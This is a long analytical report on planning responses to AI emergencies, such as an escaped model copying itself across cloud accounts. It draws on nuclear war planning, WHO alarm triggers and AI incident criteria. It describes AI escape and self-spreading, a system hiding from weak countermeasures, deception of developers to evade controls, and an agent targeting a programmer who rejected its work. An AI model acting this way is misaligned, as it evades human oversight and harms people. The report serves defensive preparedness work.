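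Working backwards from the 12-hour cut-off shows that the plan fails. Somebody has to give the order by hour 4, but the team will not have confirmed the report until hour 6. Telling leaders to be decisive cannot fix this, because the decision point comes before the information they need.

The company can save time in two ways. It can pre-authorize the first step, so that a duty officer may freeze the accounts running the copies as soon as the team confirms the report. The leaders then meet while the freeze is under way, so their 4 hours no longer add any delay. The company can also rehearse the cut-off, which in this example shortens it from 12 hours to 8, because the engineers already know whom to call at each cloud provider and what proof the provider will want.

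| Version of the plan | Confirm | Wait for leaders | Cut off | Total | Against 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first written | 6 | 4 | 12 | 22 | 6 late |
| First step pre-authorized | 6 | 0 | 12 | 18 | 2 late |
| Cut-off rehearsed | 6 | 4 | 8 | 18 | 2 late |
| Both | 6 | 0 | 8 | 14 | 2 to spare |

Either change alone improves the plan by 4 hours, which is not enough to stop the copies from getting away. A company that has made only one of them will still feel that it has improved its plan.

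With both changes, the page in the plan might read as follows, assuming the freeze takes the first 4 of the 8 hours.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption of the everyday plan | Every copy of the model runs on the company's own systems |
| Branch | If the team confirms a copy elsewhere, the duty officer freezes the accounts it runs on, and the leaders meet to decide on a full cut-off |
| Assumptions of the branch | The copies are on rented cloud machines and need at least 16 hours to reach machines that nobody can trace |
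| First decision point | Hour 8, for the duty officer to order the freeze |
| Second decision point | Hour 12, for the leaders to order the remaining 4 hours of work |
| Information needed | Whether the copies are really this model, which accounts they use and whether they are still spreading |
| Sequel after success | Keep the model offline, find out how it left and agree on the conditions for restarting it |
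| Sequel after stalemate | Give the traces of the remaining copies to the government and warn the cloud companies |
| Sequel after defeat | Treat the copies as beyond recall, tell the public and help others protect the systems most at risk |

Two spare hours is a small margin. If confirmation and cut-off are each equally likely to finish three hours early, on time or three hours late, independently of each other, the plan misses the window one time in three. The 16-hour window is also a guess, and the next model may need less time, so the company should estimate it again for every new model. If the cut-off also needs a government to declare an emergency, the total should include the time that takes. A rehearsal may also show that the cut-off doesn't work at all, which saving hours elsewhere will not fix.

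A company that dislikes giving a duty officer this power can instead call its leaders at the first alert, so that they gather while the team is still checking. With a rehearsed cut-off, this also takes 14 hours. However, the leaders have to respond to every alert, even at night, and may stop coming after several false alarms.

### Do detailed plans make people rigid?

An old objection to detailed plans, such as a table with entries for hours 8 and 12, is that people will keep following them after they stop making sense. The objection has some merit. Early American nuclear war plans, for example, were so intricate that they left presidents with few choices. People who make the objection often cite Dwight Eisenhower, usually for the view that plans are useless but planning is indispensable. That wording comes from a 1962 book by Richard Nixon, according to WIST (2010), a collection of quotations.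 The Eisenhower Library records Eisenhower's words on 14 November 1957 as "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything."

Eisenhower was speaking to the National Defense Executive Reserve, people from business and government who trained to fill federal posts in an emergency. He had set up the reserve himself in *Executive Order 10660* (Eisenhower, 1956), so he was not telling its members that their preparation was pointless. *Quote of the day from Ike* (Chemjobber, 2015) reproduces the passage, in which Eisenhower said that before the First World War, the Army's staff college at Fort Leavenworth taught with maps of Alsace-Lorraine and Champagne. Reformers thought it silly to study places where the Army would never fight, and brought in maps of Leavenworth and Gettysburg. About two years later, the Army was fighting in both French regions.

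Eisenhower concluded that because emergencies are by definition unexpected, the first step is to throw out the plans and start again, but that only people who have been planning can do this intelligently. His story supports this less well than he suggested. The maps the reformers discarded turned out to be the right ones, and an officer who had studied them would have arrived in France knowing some of the ground. Specific preparation would have helped in that case, though only by luck.

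His advice also takes time to follow. In 1990 the Americans had months to design a bombing campaign and a ground attack that were not in the draft, and their practice in July helped them do it. A company with a 16-hour window that throws out its plan and starts again will still be drafting when the copies disappear.

The armed forces have accepted part of the objection. They used to divide large plans into six standard phases, but the 2017 edition of the manual dropped them. According to the NDU Press article, fixed phases led people to expect that a plan, once begun, would run through them in order, which made it harder to discuss options with the president. Planners kept phases for lower-level operations, where thousands of people have to move in sequence. In 2017 commanders were still required to follow the manual except in exceptional circumstances. Since 2019, according to the Joint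 Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series*, it has been official advice, and the commander's judgment takes priority.

This suggests that the company should settle every detail in advance for things that take a long time to arrange and that it will need however the crisis develops, such as contacts at cloud companies, signed agreements and tested tools. Choices that depend on facts nobody has yet should stay open until their decision points. In the example, the company can script the freeze minute by minute, while the leaders' meeting needs only a deadline, a list of options and the facts to bring.

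The script can do harm if the duty officer keeps freezing cloud accounts after copies of the AI have moved to hijacked computers. The page should therefore list the signs that the officer should stop following the script, such as a copy found on a machine outside any cloud company, and the person to call when one appears.

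## Giving leaders options they are willing to use

A duty officer can follow a script, but the bigger steps in a plan need a leader's decision, and the leader may find every option unacceptable. American presidents had this problem for about twenty years because their nuclear war plan, though extremely detailed, gave them almost no options short of catastrophe. They and their advisers began asking for smaller options in 1961, but truly small ones did not become available until the late 1970s or early 1980s.

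### The plan Kennedy inherited

By 1960, several American commanders had nuclear weapons, and some targets were on more than one commander's list. To coordinate the commanders, the Pentagon set up a joint staff in Omaha under General Thomas Power, who also led the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's long-range nuclear force. In about four months, the staff wrote the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. The first edition, SIOP-62, took effect in April 1961.

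President Kennedy heard a briefing on SIOP-62, the US plan for nuclear war, in September 1961. Sagan's *SIOP-62* (1987) printed the declassified text of the briefing, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961). Planners had started with more than 80,000 potential targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. They cut these to 3,729 installations, which they could destroy by aiming at 1,060 points. At full strength, 2,244 bombers and missiles would carry 3,267 nuclear weapons.

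The plan had 14 options, but they differed only in how long the forces had to prepare. With 15 minutes' warning, the president could launch 1,685 weapons, and with 14 hours or more, all 3,267. Kennedy could spare Eastern European countries, apart from their air defences, and order that no weapon be aimed directly at a city. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that leaving anything out carried "grave risks", because the plan was "designed for execution as a whole".

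Their reasons were mostly practical. Later aircraft relied on earlier strikes to clear a path through the air defences. The staff could not quickly rework the plan once the president had given the order, and weapons held back might not survive for later use. The Soviets might also not notice any restraint. About 800 of the aim points were military, but many of these were near cities, and attacking only the military targets would still cause many millions of casualties.

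The briefing came during a crisis over Berlin. A week earlier, the White House memo *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) had warned Kennedy's military adviser that the ideas behind the plan might not suit the situation.

Some of the plan's size came from a technical setting that none of the 14 options could change. President Eisenhower had approved a minimum 75% chance of getting a weapon to each target, but the planners' average was 85%, according to Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964). Suppose each weapon has a 50% chance of arriving. Two weapons per target give a 75% chance that at least one gets through, but reaching 85% takes a third weapon per target, a 50% increase.

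### Why smaller options took so long

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, wanted options that avoided cities and kept some forces in reserve. Power thought the existing instructions were good enough, and in July 1961 he told the Joint Chiefs that his staff could go ahead with them if no new ones arrived by August.

New instructions came at the end of October. They divided the targets into nuclear forces, other military targets outside cities, and targets in cities, and combined these into five options. The resulting plan, SIOP-63, took effect in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis.

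Some of the five options were less usable than others. If they competed for forces, planners were to favour the one that struck everything in retaliation. The most restrained retaliatory option, which struck only nuclear forces, was assigned forces last, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs doubted that anyone would ever order it. Strategic Air Command historians also pointed out that a selective attack needed central control, which a nuclear war would probably destroy.

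President Nixon heard his first SIOP briefing a week after taking office in January 1969. The main options were still those of 1962, according to William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records. By 1971 the smallest option required about 3,200 weapons and the largest about 4,200, according to *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005). Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, asked for "smaller packages" that could signal resolve without starting an all-out war. The Joint Chiefs replied that small attacks would weaken the SIOP and might provoke a large response. When Kissinger flew to Omaha in 1970 to learn more, the briefers deliberately left out certain aspects of the plan, SAC's commander later reported.

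In January 1974, Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242), which required limited options. The next full plan, ready in early 1976, still consisted mainly of large attacks, according to Burr's *The Limits of Limited Nuclear War*. A year later, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, told him that most of the options that planners had written under Nixon's directive were massive too.

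Carter responded with Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), signed in July 1980. It required staff who could write new attack plans at short notice during a war, using the latest intelligence. Brzezinski's aide William Odom would have liked to get rid of the SIOP. But he included a section on prepared options so as not to "shock the SIOP people and SAC", according to the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012). Carter lost the election that November, and the Reagan administration replaced the directive in October 1981. Small options eventually entered the plans, and by the 2000s they ranged from 2 to 120 weapons.

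The White House shares the blame with the generals, because its demands were inconsistent. In 1970, Nixon showed little enthusiasm when Kissinger pressed him to order a study of the SIOP. The Middle East war of 1973 and the Watergate scandal delayed the directive. The Federation of American Scientists' *"Too Mild a Nuclear Option"?* recounts that Kissinger then complained that many of the limited options were too timid, and that too mild an attack could convince the enemy "to persevere". The work was also slow because SIOP-63 involved 1,712 aircraft, and a single aircraft might have a different target under each option.

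### The people who write the options

In 1972 Kissinger warned that the president might be "paralyzed in a crisis" because he had no option short of an all-out response. This concern is the main reason to think leaders may not use a plan that offers only one drastic option. The evidence is limited, because it is based on what officials feared in peacetime, and no president ever had to choose. But several administrations, regardless of party, reached the same conclusion.

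The evidence that planning staffs shape the decision is stronger. Power's staff set the delivery odds, chose the aim points and decided how the attacks would depend on one another. When a president later asked to leave out part of the plan, the staff could truthfully say that doing so was dangerous, because they had designed the plan that way.

They also controlled most of the ways to check the plan. In 1961 the Navy tested SIOP-62 in a war game with help from civilian organizations. Power complained that this might have compromised the plan. He stopped his own staff's manual war games, had the material destroyed and asked that other commands stop games involving SAC's forces. The Joint Chiefs later barred civilian contractors from games of current plans but let commanders keep evaluating the parts that concerned them.

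The White House could be just as secretive. *Presidential Directive/NSC-59* (Carter, 1980) was addressed to the vice president, the defense secretary, the national security adviser and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but not to the secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, who learned of it from the newspapers.

In an AI emergency, the engineers who run a company's models and data centres would have much the same advantage as the staff in Omaha. They know which systems they can shut down separately, and they could easily write a plan that offers only two choices, carrying on or stopping everything. A government that lets them write the options needs its own people who can ask why two systems have to be shut down together. They should ask while the engineers are still building those systems, since separating them later may take years.

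More options are not always better. The US nuclear war plan SIOP-63 allowed as many as 4,000 courses of action, and in 1979 a Pentagon analyst asked how many a president could "be expected to understand". His colleagues suggested preparing "building blocks" that planners could combine. For AI, staff could prepare dozens of separate measures and show the leader one page with perhaps six.

### The case against small options

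Some of the best arguments against limited nuclear options came from people working for Kissinger. In 1972 a committee he chaired warned that small strikes might be "more tempting" in a crisis, and that it had no reliable evidence that the Soviets would respond with small strikes. Winston Lord, one of his closest advisers, feared that the new policy would make Americans overconfident that they could control a nuclear war. Kissinger called Lord's paper a good one but disagreed with much of it.

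A memo from January 1974 suggests that Lord had a point. The National Security Archive's *1974 U.S. War Game Launched 54 Nuclear Weapons in Iran* (2015) describes the memo as optimistic that the "limited use" in the game could act as a signal and prevent a broader conflict. Less than a year earlier, SAC's commander had doubted that the Soviets would regard an attack with more than a few missiles as limited.

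The temptation matters less for AI, at least for the smallest measures, because pausing a training run needlessly leaves some expensive computers idle for an hour, while a needless nuclear strike is a disaster. In most AI emergencies, the greater danger is that nobody uses the small measures in time.

False confidence is as much of a problem in AI emergencies. A leader who has ordered a small first step may feel that the crisis is under control, even if copies of the system are still running elsewhere. If the system is working against the people trying to stop it, a weak first step may also prompt it to hide. So a small option needs a stated test of success and a deadline by which leaders will try something stronger if it hasn't worked.

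### Drastic options for AI

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that a government-run AGI project write crisis plans as detailed as the SIOP. The plans would cover crises such as another state stealing the trained model or insiders trying to seize power with it. The proposal already outlines a response for a pause forced by unacceptable risks, in which the United States would tell China that it had stopped, ideally show evidence of the danger, and seek a treaty.

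That much detail would be useful, provided it includes real choices. Most of the SIOP's detail concerned routes, targets and arrival times, which gave Kennedy no additional options. An AI project could likewise write a thousand pages on how to shut everything down and still leave the president with no alternative to a full shutdown.

The most drastic measures may not work, either. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, examines three last resorts against a rogue AI that has spread around the world: electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, a global internet shutdown, and specialized AI tools to fight it. According to the summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), all three are unreliable and hard to carry out, and could cause enormous harm. Vermeer told Vox that people "throw out these wild options"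 as though they were viable.

A leader would therefore weigh near-certain damage against an uncertain benefit, and might well do nothing. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes making society more resilient to the response itself. If hospitals, food suppliers and power companies can cope with a shutdown, leaders will be more willing to order one when it is necessary.

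Suppose an escaped system would do $100 billion of damage, and cutting off a region's networks would cost $40 billion and have a 50% chance of preventing that damage. On expected costs alone, a leader should act only if at least 80% sure that the escape is real (0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40). If better preparation lowers the cost of the shutdown to $20 billion, being 40% sure is enough, and the leader can act while investigators are still checking. Reliability matters as much as cost. If the $40 billion shutdown has only a 40% chance of working, even a leader who is certain of the escape only breaks even by ordering it.

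The argument is persuasive up to a point, but a leader who acts at 40% confidence will be wrong six times in ten. Resilience makes drastic action easier to order by mistake, just as critics said small options would make nuclear war easier to start. Gruetzemacher also calls resilience politically tractable, yet acknowledges that no state has acted on the existing research into feeding people after a global catastrophe.

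### A ladder of responses

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes. Class 0 measures disrupt at most a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, such as networks or groups of data centres, and Class 2 measures shut down infrastructure as basic as electricity. Leaders should use a class of measures only once the harm from an incident is roughly as large as the harm those measures would cause.

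The ladder below combines these classes with the pausing rules from *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* and the account freeze from the 16-hour example. The costs and times on the lower rungs are rough judgments.

| Step | Who orders it | Cost | How easily leaders can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor the system more closely | Duty officer | Staff time | At once |
| Pause a training run for an hour | Any technical employee, through a designated contact | Idle computers | At once, from the last saved version |
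| Extend the pause or withdraw the model | The project's board | Lost work and revenue, and users lose a service | In days or weeks, once the board accepts that restarting is safe |
| Freeze cloud accounts or isolate one data centre | Company leaders, or a duty officer with advance permission | Other customers lose service | In hours or days, after a search for hidden copies |
| Cut off many data centres or parts of the network | National leaders | Severe economic damage, and shortages if it lasts for days | The machines can restart, but the shortages last longer |
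| Shut down power and production over a wide area | The highest political authority | Catastrophic, with medical care, food and water at risk | Much of the harm is permanent |

On the lower rungs, stopping is much easier than restarting. A single junior employee can halt a training run but must justify the halt to the risk staff within about an hour, and a longer halt needs more senior approval. Restarting after a long pause requires more than a simple majority of the board. These rules make people more willing to order a pause, while keeping it hard to end one carelessly.

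Reversibility also depends on whether the threat has gone. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment too soon brings back the original threat, because a hidden copy of the AI can resume when the machines are switched back on. Engineers may need only ten minutes to reconnect a data centre but three weeks to confirm that reconnecting it is safe. Leaders should hear both figures before they give the order.

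Some emergencies move too fast for leaders to escalate step by step. If many AI systems are reacting to one another faster than people can follow, with none of them trying to escape, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading. These don't depend on a hesitant leader's decision, and they face little enough political resistance to be installed now. They are generally unsuitable for Class 2, where a false reading could turn off the power to a country. Officials may also not know at first whether they face an accident or an adversary, a problem Gruetzemacher leaves for later work.

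Even against an adversary, leaders should not have to try every measure in order. Trying three measures for six hours each would take 18 hours, and the escaped model in the earlier example needed only 16. The plan should let leaders start with a stronger measure, and staff should prepare the next one while the current one is running.

The largest gap in this ladder is between isolating one data centre and cutting off many. Gruetzemacher expects real emergencies to escalate straight from one to the other, because a system that has spread beyond one site has probably spread to many. A national leader would then face a choice similar to Kennedy's. Intermediate measures could include shutting down one model at every cloud company, or one type of chip in one region, while everything else keeps running. Engineers would have to build and test those controls before an emergency.

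## Setting the trigger for declaring an emergency

A leader with good options still needs a signal that it is time to choose one. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, has long designed such signals. It created a series of escalating phases for influenza, and it also runs a yes-or-no alarm for any health threat.

### Six phases for influenza

The phases in force in 2009 depended on how a flu virus was spreading and where.

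| Phase | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | No flu virus circulating in animals has infected people, as far as anyone knows |
| 2 | An animal flu virus has infected people |
| 3 | People fall ill singly or in small clusters, without sustained spread between them |
| 4 | The virus spreads between people well enough to sustain outbreaks in a community |
| 5 | It does so in at least two countries of one WHO region |
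| 6 | It also does so in at least one country of a different region |

The world was already at phase 3, because of H5N1 bird flu, when swine flu appeared in Mexico and the United States. WHO moved to phase 4 on 27 April 2009, to phase 5 two days later and to phase 6, a pandemic, on 11 June.

Geographic spread is a convenient trigger because laboratories can usually tell where a virus is before anyone knows how many of the infected will die. But a mild virus can reach WHO's phase 6 as easily as a deadly one. The fairly mild virus of 2009 did, which led to a long dispute over the declaration. Many countries had also tied steps in their national plans to WHO's phases, so a new phase could set off the same measures in a country with thousands of cases and a country with none.

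In 2013 WHO replaced its six pandemic phases with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. These describe the global situation. WHO advised each country to decide when to act based on its own assessment of the risk, including the severity of the disease, so the global phase no longer served as a trigger for national plans.

### An alarm for any disease

The yes-or-no alarm, formally called a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), comes from the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country. The treaty's current text, in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), defines a PHEIC as an "extraordinary event" that puts other countries at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.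 The definition sets no minimum number of cases or deaths.

The process starts with the government of the country where the outbreak is. Its officials ask four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype must be reported regardless of the answers. Notification is automatic for these four diseases, but someone still has to decide whether to declare a PHEIC.

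Requiring only two yeses out of four makes the rule deliberately loose. Suppose that each question gets a yes 70% of the time when an outbreak is a real international threat and 20% of the time when it isn't, independently of the other questions. Governments would then notify WHO of 92% of the real threats and 18% of the other outbreaks. If the rule required four yeses, they would notify WHO of only 24% of the real threats and almost none of the others.

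A loose rule for notifying WHO makes sense if notification does the government little harm. Notification would do more harm if it immediately led other countries to ban flights, so WHO usually does not share a government's report with other countries at first. WHO can also act on reports from other sources. It asks the government to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to reply. If the government refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries.

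WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), usually after consulting an Emergency Committee. According to PAHO (2023), the regional health agency for the Americas, the committee advises on whether the event is a PHEIC, when the PHEIC should end, and what temporary recommendations to issue. WHO picks the members from a roster of experts. The recommendations are not binding, and they expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. A health ministry can use a declaration as the trigger for deciding whether to use its national plan.

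WHO has declared nine public health emergencies of international concern (PHEICs). Sources differ by a day on when it declared the first and the latest, so the table uses the dates of WHO's own statements.

| Event | Declared | Ended | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 swine flu | 25 April 2009 | 10 August 2010 | More than a month after the virus emerged |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Still in force | Threat to the eradication campaign |
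| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | More than four months after Guinea reported it |
| Zika | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | Before scientists had established that Zika caused the birth defects |
| Ebola, eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | At the committee's fourth meeting |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | A week after the committee split |
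| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | Without a consensus in the committee |
| Mpox, new variant | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | On the day the committee met |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | Still in force in November 2026 | Before the committee met |

The polio emergency declaration has been in force for more than twelve years, and its committee met for the 45th time in May 2026, according to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). The declaration may help to keep vaccination campaigns going, but after twelve years it no longer alerts anyone to a new danger.

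### Two late alarms

By the time WHO declared the West African Ebola outbreak a public health emergency of international concern in August 2014, about 1,700 people had fallen ill and more than 900 had died. The delay was in convening the emergency committee, which first met that week. The International Health Regulations gave Guinea 24 hours to notify WHO, but gave WHO no deadline for deciding how to respond. WHO officials had discussed a declaration in June and worried that it would anger the affected governments and hurt their economies, according to internal emails that the Associated Press published in 2015.

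In late July a traveller carried Ebola by plane to Lagos, one of Africa's largest cities, and in early August the United States flew two infected aid workers home. Critics concluded that WHO declared an emergency only because Americans were ill. The timing is equally consistent with a response to Ebola's arrival in Lagos.

WHO's emergency committee met early in the coronavirus outbreak, on 22 and 23 January 2020, but its members could not agree on whether to declare an emergency. The political scientist Pielke quotes minutes that mention "divergent views" and advice against a declaration in *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice*. According to Devex's *WHO declares coronavirus outbreak a global public health emergency*, the experts cited a lack of information on how severe the disease was and how easily it spread. There were fewer than 1,000 confirmed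 cases and 25 reported deaths. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, followed the advice.

When the committee met again on 30 January, there were 7,818 confirmed cases in 19 countries, and Tedros declared a PHEIC. The count had risen about eightfold in a week, although some of the rise came from better testing. Declaring the emergency a week earlier probably wouldn't have changed much, since many governments did little after 30 January either. Still, the episode shows a weakness of a yes-or-no trigger. Members who thought the danger was probably serious but wanted more data could not vote for a lower level of alarm. Tedros said afterwards that the regulations should allow intermediate levels.

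A committee can also answer a different question from the one it was given. In April 2019, when Ebola had been spreading in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo for months, the committee advised against a declaration because it saw no added benefit. Under the regulations, the question is whether the event is a PHEIC, and they do not mention whether declaring one would help. A committee may reasonably worry that a declaration will cause trade bans, but if that worry affects its answer, outsiders can no longer tell whether "no" means that the danger is small or that a declaration would be unhelpful. It would be better to answer the two questions separately and publish both answers.

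### An alarm within two days

Since 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, has been quicker to act alone. In July 2022 the mpox committee failed to reach a consensus, with nine members against a declaration and six in favour. Channels TV's *Monkeypox* (2022) reports that Tedros then made the decision himself.

In May 2026, Tedros went further and declared a PHEIC before convening the committee. On 15 May, a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed that people in Ituri, a province in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, according to WHO Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026). Tedros declared the PHEIC on 17 May and convened the committee two days later. He told that month's World Health Assembly that no Director-General had previously acted in that order, according to the People's Health Movement (2026),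 a network of health activists. Under a rule dating from 2005, if the affected countries agree that the event is a PHEIC, the Director-General can declare one and then ask the committee what to recommend.

WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) relies heavily on uncertainty as a reason to act, whereas in January 2020 uncertainty had been a reason to wait. Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in Ituri, but they had found them in just 13 samples. There were also 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, and two travellers with no apparent link to each other had tested positive in Uganda's capital within a day. WHO inferred that the outbreak was probably much larger than reported.

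The quick declaration did not stop the epidemic. By 17 November there were 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Uganda had far fewer cases and, when the committee met in August, had found no new ones since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). One difference is that insecurity kept health workers out of some affected areas in the Congo. No vaccine or treatment for this virus was approved when the emergency was declared. Nobody knows how much worse the epidemic would have been if the declaration had come late. But there were already 80 suspected deaths by the day of the declaration, so the virus had been spreading unrecognized for some time, and a trigger cannot respond to unreported cases.

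### The tier that WHO added

WHO's member countries adopted a second level of alarm by consensus at the World Health Assembly on 1 June 2024. A "pandemic emergency" is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) that is caused by a communicable disease and meets four further conditions. It has spread widely within several countries, exceeds the capacity of their health systems, causes substantial social or economic disruption, and requires rapid international action involving whole governments and societies. For each of the first three conditions, a high risk is enough.

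The trigger for a pandemic emergency requires all four conditions to hold, so it is much stricter than the two-out-of-four rule for notifications. An early test came in May 2026, when WHO determined that the Ebola epidemic was a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) but not a pandemic emergency.

The pandemic emergency tier would not have helped in January 2020, because the divided committee needed a level below the PHEIC and this one is above it. The amended articles on health measures and recommendations also attach much the same duties to both levels. Declaring a pandemic emergency therefore mainly sends a stronger warning, and a national planner who wants it to trigger any action has to write that into the national plan.

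Amendments to the regulations bind every country that does not reject them in time. For most countries, the deadline was 19 July 2025, ten months after WHO's formal notice, and the amendments took effect on 19 September 2025. The United States sent its rejection on 18 July, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules* (2025). Italy also rejected the amendments that month. Most other countries accepted them by not objecting. An American plan that used a pandemic emergency as its trigger would therefore depend on a category that the US government has formally refused to recognize.

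### Choosing between designs

A graded alarm lets leaders respond to partial evidence, provided each grade calls for a different action. Otherwise, people will argue about the grade instead of the response. A yes-or-no alarm is easier to understand and works well when only one action depends on it.

Automatic triggers are best for a short list of events that are rare, easy to recognize and almost always serious. Health ministries must report smallpox, for example, so officials don't have to weigh the politics of doing so. But COVID-19 was not on the list for automatic notification, and no list can include a disease that doesn't exist yet. Discretion covers such surprises, but it also allows worries about trade to delay a decision, as they did with the Ebola emergency declaration in 2014. The International Health Regulations sensibly use both, with an automatic rule for notification and discretion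 for declaring an emergency, which is more disruptive.

For the people affected, severity matters more than spread, but it takes longer to measure because patients may die weeks after they fall ill. A plan could use spread to decide when leaders must meet, and the best estimate of severity to decide what they do.

WHO's response to Zika shows that a trigger for declaring an emergency doesn't have to require proof. WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) over clusters of birth defects that it only suspected were linked to the virus, and by April 2016 it reported a scientific consensus that Zika was the cause. Alarms raised before there is proof will sometimes be wrong, and earlier alarms will be wrong more often.

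### Ten AI incidents

Triggers for AI emergencies are much newer, and researchers have only begun to test them. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident requires an international response and applies them to ten incidents.

The criteria form a flowchart. The first two are whether AI was a cause and whether the law excludes the incident, as it may for military systems. Under the third, three kinds of event go directly to the highest level, even before any harm occurs: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and loss of control by the developer. The fourth groups incidents that share a root cause. The fifth covers the type of harm and its severity on a five-point scale. The sixth is whether containing the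 harm requires several countries, and the seventh is whether permanent damage in one country affects others. The last covers near misses that reveal a wider weakness.

Each incident ends up as "escalate" (international coordination), "alert" (information sharing or help) or "discard".

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's coding tool for espionage | Escalate |
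| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualized images of people without consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-made content | Escalate |
| Pro-Russian websites seeded the training data of chatbots | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
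| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

Gomez and colleagues conclude that the criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe incidents with a clear AI cause. The test is limited because the same people wrote the criteria and judged the results. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and they do not estimate how often the criteria would raise a false alarm.

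Some of the escalations look weakly justified. The flowchart's fifth step requires severity 4 or 5, and the Grok images and the psychological harm passed it after the team added up many small cases. But the team also reports that neither incident reached level 4 in any single category by the scale's numerical descriptions, so escalating them took human judgment as well as the scale. The espionage case triggered immediate escalation, although it isn't obvious which of the three conditions it met.

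The discarded school shooting case shows that incident criteria cover only part of the problem. AI was not a cause of the shooting, but it could have provided a warning, because OpenAI's systems had flagged the user's violent conversations. An emergency planner would want to know why nobody acted on the flag, however the incident is classified.

### Laws that wait for harm

The exercise is useful mainly because it revealed four patterns that lead regulators to miss incidents. Gomez and colleagues found them by comparing their results with two laws. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents".

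The first pattern is waiting for confirmed harm. Under SB 53, as Gomez and colleagues read it, the theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The EU's definition covers incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fundamental rights are a partial exception to the pattern, because an infringement may come before any physical harm. A thief who copies a model's weights may not use them for months, and the developer may never see the resulting harm. Under these definitions, the best time to respond would pass without a report.

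SB 53 has one trigger that doesn't require harm, for a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. It applies only outside tests meant to bring out such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law is so narrow that it may not have covered the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026. SB 53 covers loss of control only when it causes death or injury, and there were no reports of either. Whether the deception trigger applied would depend on how the models got out.

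Incident reports can also arrive too late. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The escaped model in the earlier example needed 16 hours to get beyond reach.

The second pattern is judging each incident alone. At the peak, Grok's users were making about 6,700 of the images an hour. One image might score 2 or 3 on the severity scale, while the millions together score 4 or 5. DORA, the EU's rules for financial companies, already requires banks to add up computer failures with the same root cause.

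The third pattern is that some thresholds are hard to test. A developer cannot easily tell from its own data whether it has infringed an obligation that protects fundamental rights. SB 53's thresholds for a catastrophe are clear, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but they are so high that a breach that psychologically harms 10,000 people would fall below them. DORA's thresholds are in between, and include more than 100,000 affected clients, an outage of more than 24 hours, and losses above €100,000.

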